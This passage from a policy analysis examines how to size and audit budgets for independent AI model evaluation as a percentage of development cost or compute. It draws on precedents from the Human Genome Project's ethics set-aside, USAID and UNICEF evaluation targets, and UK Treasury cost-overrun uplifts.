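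The teacher may also belong to another company. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Including Claude's development cost in MiniMax's spending would count it twice, since Anthropic has already paid it. But ignoring the teacher would make MiniMax's model look much cheaper than its abilities suggest.

A similar gap appears when a developer starts from a published open model. The developer may pay only for the last stage of training, even though its product depends on all the earlier stages. It makes sense to count the inherited compute when deciding whether a model needs scrutiny. Counting it toward a fee is harder to justify, because a small company that adapted an open model could owe a percentage of a training run it could never have afforded.

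The opposite error arises when one developer builds several products on the same base model. Suppose the base costs $500 million and each of five versions costs another $10 million to train. The developer has spent $550 million, but counting the full cost of the base for each version gives a total of $2.55 billion.

Synthetic data, which models generate for other models to learn from, can take a lot of compute to produce before the training run begins. An explanatory passage of the EU AI Act counts generating this data towards training compute, along with fine-tuning. Under a narrower rule, a developer could generate the data in a separate project and leave its cost out of development spend.

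Failed runs and discarded research cost money but produce no released model to which that cost can be assigned. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became known for a training cost of about $6 million, but that figure covered only the official training of one model, not earlier research and experiments. Casper and colleagues use it as an example of how much it matters which costs are counted. A developer could reasonably leave out some failures, since an abandoned experiment adds nothing to the risk of the finished product. But researchers learn from failures, and a developer could easily describe a useful experiment as an abandoned one.

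Shared infrastructure needs its own rule. Networks, storage and spare chips support every job in a data centre, and a developer can divide their cost by chip-hours, number of jobs or some other measure. Each method gives a different base for the same model.

Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit itemised reports that an auditor can check, and that cost and compute have separate thresholds. The separation is useful because paying experts to write training examples, for instance, adds millions of dollars in cost but almost no compute.

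They also want accounting rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risk. If the base includes the cost of building safeguards, a developer that adds more of them pays a higher fee. Excluding that cost removes the penalty but gives the developer a reason to label other work as safety work.

### When development ends

Setting a fee as a percentage of a model's development cost assumes that development ends at some point. Many developers update a model every few weeks without retraining it from scratch, and Heim and Koessler thought it impractical to measure compute again after each round of fine-tuning. If the fee were due only at a major release, a company could delay payment by calling every improvement an update. Charging the fee each calendar quarter or year avoids this problem, but then the money is no longer tied to a particular model, and someone has to divide it among the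 evaluations needed.

When a budget is set also matters. Setting it before training lets evaluators hire people and build tests while the model is still in development, but the amount then depends on a forecast. If a developer planned a $500 million run and spent $750 million, a 1 per cent budget would be $2.5 million too small. Waiting for the final accounts gives the right figure, but the money may arrive after the model's release, too late for the results to affect the decision to release it. One solution is to pay on the forecast and settle the difference later.

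Basing the percentage on last year's accounts is simpler, but it works badly when spending grows as fast as it has recently. One per cent of Anthropic's compute bill was $73 million for all of 2025 and about $90 million for just the first six months of 2026.

### Logging and classifying compute

Most of these bases depend on records that only the developer holds. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, with embedded evaluators monitoring the figures. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own compute allocation.

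Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, took the idea further on 10 November in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He wants companies to report regularly how much compute goes to research, safety and customers, and third-party auditors to verify the reports. He aims to make a slowdown in AI development verifiable, but the same records could support an evaluation budget.

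A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how the records would work. A developer would log every job in chip-hours. Research entries would also identify the job's owner, code and data, and entries for customer use would include the account key and number of tokens. The developer would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, estimate idle capacity, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Any job that made models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety.

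In their example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of compute, serving customers 19 per cent and idle chips 7 per cent. Research with little effect on capabilities takes 4 per cent, and the classifiers that watch for misuse take another 4 per cent. The developer would publish this breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, so that readers could judge whether any should have been counted as capabilities research.

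With such a log, an auditor could trace the base of an evaluation budget to individual jobs instead of relying on the company's figure. The log could also show failed runs and synthetic data generation, which company accounts merge into larger totals. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat. An error of that size in the base would only change a 1 per cent share to about 0.94 or 1.06 per cent.

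It would matter more for the evaluators' side of the fraction. If the 6 per cent refers to all of a developer's compute, it is several times larger than a 1 per cent share, so nobody could find evaluators' use by subtracting the other categories from the total. The proposal also has no category for independent evaluation. An outside tester with an ordinary account would probably be counted as a customer, and an embedded one as an internal user. But the log records account keys, so a developer could mark the ones that belong to evaluators, and the evaluators could compare the total use under those keys with their own records.

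Dean and Larsen worry most that developers will cheat by using chips outside the log or misclassifying capabilities work. They want false reports to carry legal liability, first through the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures. An evaluation fee on research compute would give developers another reason to misclassify work. A fee on all compute would remove that reason, because relabelling a job doesn't change the total, but developers could still save money by hiding chips.

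## What did the Human Genome Project's set-aside for ethics research achieve?

The best-known precedent for a percentage rule comes from the Human Genome Project, an international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, reserved 3 to 5 per cent of their genome budgets for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). NIH was still doing so in 2023.

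### How Watson arrived at the number

At a press conference on 1 October 1988, James Watson, who was to lead NIH's part of the project, announced in answer to a reporter's question that some of the budget would pay for studies of the project's effects on society. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, says that Watson made the decision alone and that it surprised the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH. Juengst ran NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, so he knew the programme well but also had reason to defend it.

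Accounts of the set-aside's size differ. Juengst gives it as 3 to 5 per cent, but the New York Times reported "as much as 3%" at the time, according to *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024), which calls the percentage relatively arbitrary. Watson later wrote that a lower percentage might have looked like tokenism, and that he could not then see a wise use for a larger sum. So he based the limits on appearances and on how much useful work he thought there was to fund, rather than on a priced list of studies. In 1991 he told a House subcommittee that the share could reach 10 per cent by 1996, but it stayed at about half that.

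The set-aside also had a political motive. Earlier abuses of genetics, including forced sterilisation in America and the crimes of Nazi Germany, left the project open to suspicion. Watson once said that he had set the money aside to "preempt the critics", and wrote that without an ethics programme, people might have taken him for a closet eugenicist.

NIH planned to set aside 3 per cent at first and 5 per cent within three years. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that it reached 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy had no set-aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. It then committed 3 per cent, which Juengst says it was "embarrassed into", and stayed at that level. In 1993 the NIH Revitalization Act made the share NIH had already reached a legal minimum, requiring it to spend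 "not less than 5 percent" of its genome centre's budget on the work.

### What the percentage came to in dollars

The genome budgets grew quickly, so a constant percentage produced a rising sum. The table applies the two percentages to the yearly totals in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*.

| Fiscal year | NIH genome budget | 5% of it | Department of Energy genome budget | 3% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
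| 1991 | $87.4 million | $4.4 million | $47.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 1995 | $153.8 million | $7.7 million | $68.7 million | $2.1 million |
| 1999 | $225.7 million | $11.3 million | $89.9 million | $2.7 million |
| 2003 | $372.8 million | $18.6 million | $64.2 million | $1.9 million |

The calculated amount more than quadrupled at NIH in twelve years. At the Department of Energy it fell at the end because the department's genome budget shrank, and the department closed its ELSI programme once the first sequence was complete.

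Actual spending was somewhat lower than these percentages suggest. NIH spent $1.57 million on ELSI in fiscal year 1990 and a little over $58 million by the end of fiscal year 1999, about 4 per cent of its genome budgets for those ten years. The department spent $18.2 million, about 2.8 per cent of its own. One reason for NIH's gap may be that the percentage applied only to the centre's money for grants, as Juengst describes it, while the full genome budget also covered administration and contracts. Those costs were too small to explain the whole gap. Some of the rest may reflect the low share in the first year and delays between budgeting and spending.

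The choice of base also affected the size of the set-aside after NIH's genome centre opened its own laboratories. NHGRI's *Funding History* (2008), published by the centre under the name it took in 1997, the National Human Genome Research Institute, lists $271 million for the genome project and $335 million for the whole institute in what appears to be fiscal year 2000. Five per cent would be $13.5 million of the project's funding or $16.8 million of the institute's. NHGRI now calculates the share on its budget for research outside the institute, which excludes its own laboratories.

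The set-aside stopped growing quickly when the genome budget did. In 2016 it was $18.9 million, about the same as 5 per cent of the genome budget in 2003, but worth less after inflation. It reached $23 million in 2021, or 5.26 per cent of the budget for research outside the institute.

These sums were large for ethics research but small for genetics. Nancy Wexler, the psychologist who first chaired the programme's advisory group, thought the programme was probably the largest in biomedical ethics in the world. But by 1993 the NIH programme had paid out a little over $10 million in total, and Juengst remarks that one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received the same amount that year alone.

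### Grants, a research field and advice

By September 1991, NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. A review NHGRI published in 2000 counted more than 190 research and education projects at NIH and more than 95 at the Department of Energy. Dividing spending through 1999 by these counts gives very roughly $300,000 per NIH project and $190,000 per Department of Energy project.

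Most of the money has gone to researchers who chose their own subjects and competed for grants. These grants took 71 per cent of the set-aside in fiscal year 2023, according to ELSIhub (2024), a resource centre that the programme funds. In 2004 NHGRI also created centres of excellence to bring ethicists, lawyers and geneticists together and to train new researchers. In 2020 it spent about $4 million, or 18 per cent, on training.

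The set-aside succeeded in building a research field. Dolan and colleagues say there was virtually no earlier literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow assessments and some sociology. Scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books on genetics and society. Other countries copied the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government earmarked 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics programme for similar research.

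The research changed medical practice in cystic fibrosis testing, for example. In 1989 scientists found a gene linked to the disease, which raised the prospect of testing healthy people to see whether they were carriers. Little was known about how people would react to the results or what counselling they would need. People mainly use such results to decide about having children, so the subject was tied to abortion, and other NIH institutes had not funded the research. The ELSI programme paid for seven studies and had the investigators compare their work. The American Society of Human Genetics urged caution about screening until the studies were complete. Boyer and McEwen's *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* reports that the results informed an NIH conference in 1997, and that two medical colleges based practice guidelines on the conference's recommendations.

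The programme's advice also changed the genome project. In 1995 it emerged that most of the material for the first reference sequence came from one person. Project scientists thought this acceptable because they had anonymised the material. Some ELSI researchers objected that anyone who identified the donor could expose the donor and their relatives to discrimination. Project staff then drew up a procedure for recruiting more donors with proper consent, which may have slowed the work.

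The HapMap Project, a later study of human variation, went more slowly because ELSI advisers insisted on consulting the communities whose members gave samples. Juengst also cites the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. An ELSI-funded historian correctly predicted that the plan would meet political opposition in the Third World. NIH and the Department of Energy then declined to support it until its backers had better relations with the people they wanted to study. In each of these cases the ethicists had to persuade the scientists or their funders, because the set-aside gave them no authority to stop anything.

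### Effects on law

The effects on law are harder to establish. The clearest case concerns genetic testing of job applicants. In 1991 the ELSI working group, a panel of outside experts that advised both agencies, asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the new Americans with Disabilities Act would stop employers from screening people by their genes. The commission first said that the Act covered only tests that diagnosed an existing disability. ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department then argued over the question for about three years. By 1995 the commission had accepted that the Act covered all genetic testing before employment.

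The path to protections in health insurance was less direct. A task force set up by the working group recommended that insurers not use genetic information to deny people coverage, and the Clinton administration included the task force's recommendations in the 1993 health reform bill. The bill failed, but the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 did prevent a genetic prediction from counting as a pre-existing condition when the person was not ill.

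Boyer and McEwen also credit early ELSI research with laying the groundwork for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. Dolan and colleagues say that ELSI findings informed a government committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that the gene-patent holder Myriad Genetics lost. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has shown how the law or the court case would have turned out without the programme.

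The people making the claims are also close to the programme. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen were programme directors, Juengst was its first chief, and Dolan and colleagues have ties to a centre it funds. They know the history in detail and report the criticisms at length, but an outside comparison of genetics with a similar science that had no set-aside would be stronger evidence than any of their accounts.

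### Who controlled the money and the topics

Some scientists thought the money was a waste. At a briefing in 1990, one senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "self-styled 'ethicists'". Opponents of the genome project worried instead that Watson was buying off people who would otherwise have made trouble. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not seek NIH money, to keep its views independent.

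Watson gave people some reason to be suspicious. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, reported that he had told a meeting he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done".

Juengst argues in the programme's defence that the grant system kept NIH at a distance from the research. Researchers proposed their own projects, and fellow experts judged them. Officials once cancelled an approved conference grant, but reinstated it after a national controversy. Grantees also criticised the project in print, some attacking the idea that genes explain most of human biology. Juengst quotes a geneticist who said he had never seen another federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it".

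The question of whether the genome project deserved its money was excluded from the start. George Annas and Sherman Elias, early grantees, noticed that this issue, perhaps the most important, had received no priority rating in a list of research needs. They did not complain, because they thought a project was the wrong body to pay for an independent judgement of its own worth.

Peer review protected individual grants but not the working group, which depended on the two agencies for its budget and members and had begun to draft policy. Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on the genetics of behaviour. According to Karabin and colleagues, he and his staff also delayed its reply to *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed racial differences in intelligence test scores. Andrews resigned in February 1996, citing interference with the group's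 budget and statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission.

Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered an outside evaluation. Its report, which NHGRI has published, recommended that a new committee under the health secretary take over policymaking and that a smaller group oversee the grants. The working group's remaining members resigned. Dolan and colleagues leave readers to decide whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence. They also point out that policy work continued in other government committees, though few were truly independent of NIH.

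The 5 per cent floor did not help the working group, because NIH could obey the law while the group lost its role. Troy Duster, the sociologist who stood in for Andrews, criticised the percentage and asked why the split should not be 50:50. A larger share would have paid for more research, but on its own it would have left the same officials in charge.

Funders could influence which topics were studied without vetoing any. Andrews recalled a funding cycle in which all but one of the projects concerned two genes that Collins's own research group was studying. Andrews had resigned in protest and may not be impartial, but this account is hard to reconcile with Juengst's description of researchers following their own interests. The 2000 review also found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies in the NIH programme, and suggested that the standard grant format might be responsible.

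### The weak link to policy

In 1992 a House committee found that the programmes were good at supporting academic research but had "no process" for giving Congress timely and independent policy advice. It recommended a separate advisory commission. According to a background paper for the Institute of Medicine, the programme had no authority over policy and no clear way of getting its findings to policymakers.

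Juengst thinks this criticism came largely from people who wanted a new national bioethics commission and so had to show that existing bodies could not do the job. He called the programme an "un-commission", a standing community of experts who could take a problem to whichever body could deal with it. His best example is research on families with inherited diseases. The rules on human subjects did not settle whether a researcher should recruit someone through a relative, or how to publish a family tree without identifying people. These questions were on none of the programme's priority lists, but scientists and patients raised them at an ELSI conference in 1991, and within about two years federal officials had added a chapter on them to the guidebook for research review boards.

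This shows that research can reach policy without a formal channel. It is weaker evidence that important findings will usually reach it, because the route depended on who attended a meeting and which officials took an interest. Dolan and colleagues accept that requiring ELSI research to prove a direct effect on policy would be a mistake, but they want its funders to say clearly who should turn findings into policy.

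### What carries over to testing AI models

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral presents the genome project, with its 5 per cent for ethics, as a model for public investment in AI. The set-aside is good evidence that a percentage can last, since the money has continued under several directors and for two decades after the sequence was finished. Like OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent for safety, it began as an announcement with no published calculation behind it. The difference is that Congress made it a legal minimum within five years, and outsiders can compare NIH's spending with the budget it came from.

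The 1996 dispute is also relevant to AI evaluation. A developer could pay outside evaluators the promised share and still decide which models they tested, which questions they asked and what they published. Peer review gave ELSI grantees some protection from this kind of control, because people other than the project's leaders judged the proposals. The working group had no equivalent protection, and an evaluator that a developer hires directly would be in much the same position.

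Embedded evaluation has a precedent. From 2000 to 2006 NIH ran a $30 million study of screening for haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron, and placed ELSI researchers inside the project. According to Karabin and colleagues, NIH used its request for proposals to fix the researchers' questions and the periods in which they could work. They studied people who had been through screening and left out those who might have refused it. Their evidence still mattered, since medical bodies advised against screening the general population partly because of concerns about cost, insurance and psychological effects. But the researchers could not ask whether the study should go ahead. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could have daily access to its staff and still face similar limits in their contract.

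The percentage cannot be applied directly to AI evaluation, because it paid for a different kind of work. ELSI researchers studied the consequences of genetics for patients, employers, insurers and society. They had no power to test or delay the project's work, and a historian of eugenics did not need the sequencing laboratories' permission. AI evaluators can do little without access to the model, and their task is to assess it, preferably before its release. The cystic fibrosis studies were the closest ELSI came to this kind of testing, and six years passed between the call for proposals and the conference that drew on the results, whereas AI evaluators often get 10 to 14 days.

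The genome budgets also grew slowly enough for a new field to keep up. NIH's genome budget took twelve years to grow a little over fourfold, and the ethics programme was training researchers for much of that time. Anthropic's compute for research and internal use grew by a larger factor in a single year.

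## What became of percentage rules in aid, construction, spacecraft software and clinical trials?

Two aid agencies set percentage targets for evaluation spending and struggled to reach them. Unlike the legal minimum for the genome project's ethics programme, these targets were backed by little beyond the agencies' own policies. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of America's foreign aid until 2025, aimed from 2011 to spend about 3 per cent of its programme money on outside evaluation. UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, has a target of 1 per cent.

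The British Treasury uses a different kind of percentage for construction, to correct the cost estimates of public projects. A consultancy calculated these percentages from the overruns of earlier projects.

### USAID's 3 per cent

Aid evaluations assess whether projects achieved their aims. In 2012, for example, another American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), released evaluations of five projects that trained farmers. The projects had met or exceeded their immediate targets, but their effect on farmers' incomes was mixed. Without the evaluations, MCC would have known about the training but little about how it affected incomes.

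In its evaluation policy of January 2011, USAID (2011) committed an average of about 3 per cent of its total programme dollars to external evaluation. An evaluation counted as external if USAID, not the organisation running the project, commissioned it and an independent expert from outside the agency led the team. The leader could have no fiduciary relationship with that organisation, but the other team members could be mostly USAID staff. Routine monitoring did not count towards the 3 per cent.

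USAID adopted the policy because evaluation had declined. Its offices submitted nearly 500 evaluations to the agency's archive in 1994 and only about 170 in 2009, although the programme money it managed had almost tripled. Evaluations per dollar had fallen by almost 90 per cent. The decline was a good argument for more evaluation, but USAID gave no calculation for the 3 per cent figure.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, called the share "astonishing" and defended it as a "crude quantity rule". It argued that USAID's staff had poor incentives to learn from projects because the agency's main activity was carrying them out, and that a fixed share would at least remove lack of money as an excuse. It also warned that the agency could spend the money without learning anything.

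The policy was inconsistent about how binding the figure was. One passage required each operating unit, such as a country mission, to spend "at least 3 percent" on average, while another committed the agency to "approximately 3 percent". In March, USAID (2011) softened the requirement further, telling staff it was a goal that the agency would reach over time.

The same guidance applied the percentage to a unit's whole programme budget for the year. A unit with $100 million would aim to spend about $3 million on evaluation, but it could spend all of that on evaluating a few projects. USAID might provide limited central funds for some priority programmes, and the policy accepted that units might sometimes have to take money from the projects themselves.

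A second rule required each unit to evaluate every pilot project, whatever its size, and every "large" project, meaning one at or above the unit's average project size. USAID intended this to cover most of the money it managed, but the rule didn't guarantee that. If a unit had nine projects of $9 million and one of $19 million, the average would be $10 million, so only the $19 million project would count as large, and it would account for just 19 per cent of the money.

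### How much USAID spent

The agency's inspector general expressed doubts about both rules in its *Audit of USAID's Evaluation Policy Implementation*. The auditors recommended that USAID determine whether 3 per cent was realistic for every unit and allow more flexibility if it was not. They also wanted USAID to work out what it had intended by the large-project rule.

The auditors also recommended written guidance on keeping records of evaluation spending and of how units calculated it, probably because good records did not already exist. Without such records, a spending target is very difficult to enforce, because it is hard to tell an office that spends 1 per cent from one that spends 3 per cent.

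*From Evidence to Learning* (2017), a review of American aid evaluation, found that many USAID bureaus and missions had struggled to follow the guidance on funding. The Lugar Center and the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network, two organisations that want aid to work better, drew on surveys and interviews with more than 70 people for the review, including current and former agency staff.

The number and cost of evaluations give a rough idea of the shortfall. USAID completed an average of 236 evaluations a year from 2011 to 2015. Most of the American aid evaluations examined in *Foreign Assistance*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cost less than $200,000. At $200,000 each, USAID's evaluations would have cost about $47 million a year, which is 3 per cent of a $1.6 billion budget.

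USAID's programmes cost far more than that. To reach 3 per cent of even a $10 billion budget, the average evaluation would have had to cost about $1.3 million. This suggests but does not establish that USAID as a whole spent much less than 3 per cent, because a few expensive studies with large household surveys could raise the average well above the typical price.

Evaluation still increased after 2011. The agency averaged 236 evaluations a year, up from 134 in the five years before the policy. A study that scored the reports on 37 criteria found that their average score rose from 5.56 out of 10 in 2009 to 6.69 in 2012, and that the share stating the evaluation's limitations rose from 38 to 64 per cent. It is hard to know how much the spending target contributed, because the same policy made some evaluations compulsory and set standards for the reports, and the agency trained 1,600 staff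 in monitoring and evaluation over about five years.

Weak evaluation methods remained common. GAO rated 75 per cent of USAID's evaluations medium or high quality, but it found inadequate sampling, data collection or analysis in almost 40 per cent of those it reviewed across the aid agencies. The Lugar Center and its partner thought underfunding was probably one reason, because surveys of the people a project serves are among the main costs of an evaluation.

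MCC required an independent evaluation of every project in its agreements with recipient countries. Its evaluations had a median cost of about $269,000, compared with medians of roughly $88,000 to $178,000 at USAID and two government departments. GAO rated 88 per cent of MCC's evaluations as medium or high quality. Paying more for each study may have helped, but price can't be the whole explanation, because MCC was also a younger agency that had planned for evaluation since its creation.

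The State Department's evaluation policy required bureaus to complete a certain number of evaluations. An audit found that 40 per cent of bureaus had not done so, and that 45 per cent of the documents the department labelled as evaluations did not meet its own definition. A spending rule has the same weakness, since an office can reach a percentage by charging other work to the evaluation budget.

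### From a share of money to a list of projects

USAID revised its policy in autumn 2016, after reviewing the audits and several studies of the quality of its evaluations and how staff used them. It changed the requirements for when evaluations should take place and strengthened the requirements for sharing and using the results.

By October 2020, USAID (2020) required an external evaluation of every activity that it expected to cost more than $20 million, and of each "intermediate result" in a country strategy, meaning a step towards the strategy's main objectives. Where feasible, new and untested approaches still needed an impact evaluation, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the project. According to the *2022 Federal Index* by Results for America (2022), a nonprofit that promotes the use of evidence in government, the next update came in April 2021 and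 aimed to simplify implementation and broaden coverage.

A threshold of $20 million is easier to apply than an average because an auditor needs to know only the activity's expected cost. Under the 2011 rule, a unit that added several small projects would lower its average, so a medium-sized project could become "large" without changing. An office could avoid the fixed threshold by splitting a $30 million activity in two, although the rule on intermediate results might still apply.

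Some other fields choose what to check more directly by risk. NASA concentrates its independent checks of spacecraft software on the systems whose failure would do the most damage. In clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged companies to focus monitoring on the most important data and the most likely sources of error, instead of comparing every entry with the patient's records. USAID's threshold was a cruder guide because a project's cost doesn't always match its risk.

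### UNICEF's 1 per cent

UNICEF's target of 1 per cent is lower than USAID's, and its shortfall is better documented. UNICEF spent 0.33 per cent of its programme budget on evaluation in 2011, according to the United Nations Evaluation Group's *UNICEF Peer Review Report Annexes* (2017). The share rose to 0.5 per cent in 2014 and 0.7 per cent, or $35.5 million, in 2016. The 2016 figures imply a programme budget of about $5.1 billion, so UNICEF would have needed roughly another $15 million that year to meet its target.

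In 2018 UNICEF's Executive Board, which is made up of member governments, gave the organisation until the end of 2019 to meet its target for evaluation spending, but it missed the deadline. Reporting on 2020, UNICEF (2021) said that spending was still below the target. It blamed a smaller allocation from its pooled evaluation fund and the pandemic, which had led offices to collect data online, and expected spending to recover as lockdowns ended. The pandemic does not explain the missed deadline, however, because it began after 2019.

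| Year | Spending on evaluation across UNICEF | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.33% | |
| 2014 | 0.5% | |
| 2016 | 0.7% | |
| 2020 | Below 1% | |
| 2023 | Below 1%, with progress towards the target declining further | Apparently above 1% |
| 2024 | Higher than in 2023 | Above 1% |
| 2025 | Below 1%, with the amount stable | |

UNICEF's *Revised evaluation policy* (2023) kept the commitment to 1 per cent and aimed to make the funding adequate and predictable. But UNICEF's *Evaluation function annual report* (2024) reported that progress towards the target declined further in 2023, and the 2026 edition described spending in 2025 as "consistently below the 1 per cent benchmark".

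The difference between headquarters and the whole organisation helps to explain the failure. If headquarters spends more than 1 per cent on evaluation but UNICEF as a whole spends less, the regional and country offices must together be below 1 per cent. These offices run UNICEF's programmes and do much of its evaluation, and each has other uses for its money. The board's target applies only to the organisation as a whole, so a country office can spend little on evaluation without breaking any rule that applies to it. USAID had set its target for each unit, which should have avoided this problem, but its units also struggled to meet the target.

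UNICEF's documents also describe the base differently. The 2017 review used the programme budget, the board's decision referred to programme expenditure, and the 2024 report mentioned the overall budget. If an agency budgets $5 billion, spends $4.5 billion and puts $45 million into evaluation, it meets a 1 per cent target based on expenditure but misses one based on the budget.

UNICEF's target may have done some good even though UNICEF missed it. Its evaluation share doubled between 2011 and 2016, though the totals don't show whether it would have risen anyway. Evaluation staff have also had to report the shortfall to the board in successive years, so the governments on the board know that UNICEF is spending less than it promised. USAID's inspector general could not readily establish whether each of that agency's units was spending less than promised.

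### How the Treasury turned overruns into percentages

The British government requires its departments to estimate a project's costs and benefits before approving it. The Treasury's manual for these estimates, the *Green Book*, covers optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and to overestimate benefits. Departments correct for this bias by adding a percentage, called an uplift, to the estimated cost. An uplift doesn't reserve money for checking, but it is a useful comparison because the percentages were based on records.

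The Treasury commissioned those records from an engineering consultancy. For Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), researchers compared the planned and actual performance of 50 public projects from the previous 20 years, each costing more than £40 million in 2001 prices. They measured optimism bias like this:

optimism bias = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost × 100%

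A road that was expected to cost £100 million but cost £147 million would have an optimism bias of 47 per cent. This was the average for the capital cost of conventionally procured projects, after adjusting for inflation. Building work also took 17 per cent longer than planned.

The averages differed widely between types of project. "Standard" buildings included ordinary offices and general hospitals, while "non-standard" ones had a difficult site or an unusual design. HM Treasury published its uplifts the following year in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* and took most of them straight from the averages.

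| Type of project | Average overrun in capital cost | Starting uplift | Level to aim for by contract award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and software development | 214% | 200% | 10% |

The Treasury calls the starting uplift an "upper bound", which is misleading. The uplift is close to the average overrun, so some projects will overrun by more, as the Treasury acknowledges in a footnote.

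Before 2002, the Treasury dealt with the problem indirectly, through a discount rate of 6 per cent a year that included an implicit allowance for risk. Discounting reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. Mott MacDonald objected that a single rate ignores differences in risk between projects. A high rate also favours projects that postpone their costs, because it makes a bill due in 20 years look much smaller. Separate uplifts for each type of project were an improvement on both counts.

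### A worked example

The Treasury's example is a specialist hospital with an estimated capital cost of £100 million. Because the building is non-standard, the planners start with an uplift of 51 per cent, or £51 million. If they do nothing about the causes of past overruns, they should expect to spend £151 million.

Planners can lower the uplift by dealing with the causes of overruns. Mott MacDonald asked people who had worked on the projects how much each cause contributed to the overrun. For non-standard buildings, an inadequate business case accounted for 23 per cent and poor contractors for 5 per cent. Planners score how far they have dealt with each cause, from 0 to 1, and multiply the score by the cause's contribution.

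| Cause of past overruns | Contribution to the overrun | Score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
| Complex design | 3% | 1.0 | 3% |
| Characteristics of the site | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Total | | | about 24% |

The planners have dealt with about 24 per cent of the usual causes, so they keep the other 76 per cent of the uplift. Since 76 per cent of 51 is about 39, the expected cost is £139 million. The precautions cost £890,000, most of which pays for a better business case. Hiring only contractors who have built this kind of hospital before costs nothing. The total is about £140 million, £11 million less than without the precautions.

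A percentage that falls as risks are managed needs its own outside check, because the planners have an interest in scoring themselves highly. The Treasury therefore wants clear evidence that they have dealt with a cause, and says somebody independent should verify it before the uplift is reduced.

Planners can use the same method for delays. If building the hospital is expected to take 28 months, the starting uplift of 39 per cent raises that to about 39 months, and the same precautions reduce it to about 36.

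### How good the records were

Mott MacDonald began with 80 projects and found enough information on only 50. The Treasury had suggested most of the 80, choosing the largest in any programme with more than ten, so the sample was neither random nor typical of smaller projects. Dividing the sample by project type left some groups very small, and a single project strongly affected the 214 per cent figure for equipment and development. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether an original estimate already included money for unexpected costs.

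Judgement also influenced the results. In civil engineering, recorded delays averaged 34 per cent for standard projects and 15 per cent for non-standard ones, although the researchers had expected non-standard projects to have the longer delays. They attributed this to most of the standard projects being roads, which are prone to environmental problems. The published uplifts for delay are 20 per cent for standard projects and 25 per cent for non-standard ones. Mott MacDonald says it adjusted its guidance for recent improvements in how the government bought and managed projects, but here the adjustment also reversed which type of project had the longer delays.

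Projects under the Private Finance Initiative, in which private companies raised the money and took on many of the risks, had an average capital overrun of 1 per cent. This can't be compared directly with the 47 per cent for conventional projects, because the researchers took the private projects' estimates from a later stage of planning, when much less was uncertain. They also counted only extra payments by the government, which left out contractors' own losses.

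The uplifts were still much better supported than the aid agencies' targets. A critic could question how a hospital on the project list was classified and repeat the calculation with new data. Mott MacDonald also explained the weaknesses of its sample, so users knew which figures to trust least.

### How the uplifts changed after 2002

The Treasury asked departments to collect data on their own projects and to use the generic uplifts until they had something better. The Department for Transport soon went further and published guidance by Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher known for his studies of cost overruns. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) built on the Treasury's advice and Mott MacDonald's review.

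The Department for Transport's later guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, requires an "outside view", in which planners look at how similar schemes turned out and derive the uplift from a statistical model of the results. Planners taking an inside view list what might go wrong with their own scheme and price each item, but the optimism that distorts the cost estimate probably distorts the list as well.

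The Treasury's generic figures have changed much less. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies a 66 per cent uplift to a hypothetical infrastructure project with an estimated cost of £100 million, classed as non-standard civil engineering. Mott MacDonald calculated the same uplift 24 years earlier. A department without its own data would still be relying on projects from the 1980s and 1990s, even though Mott MacDonald had already noticed that estimates were becoming more accurate.

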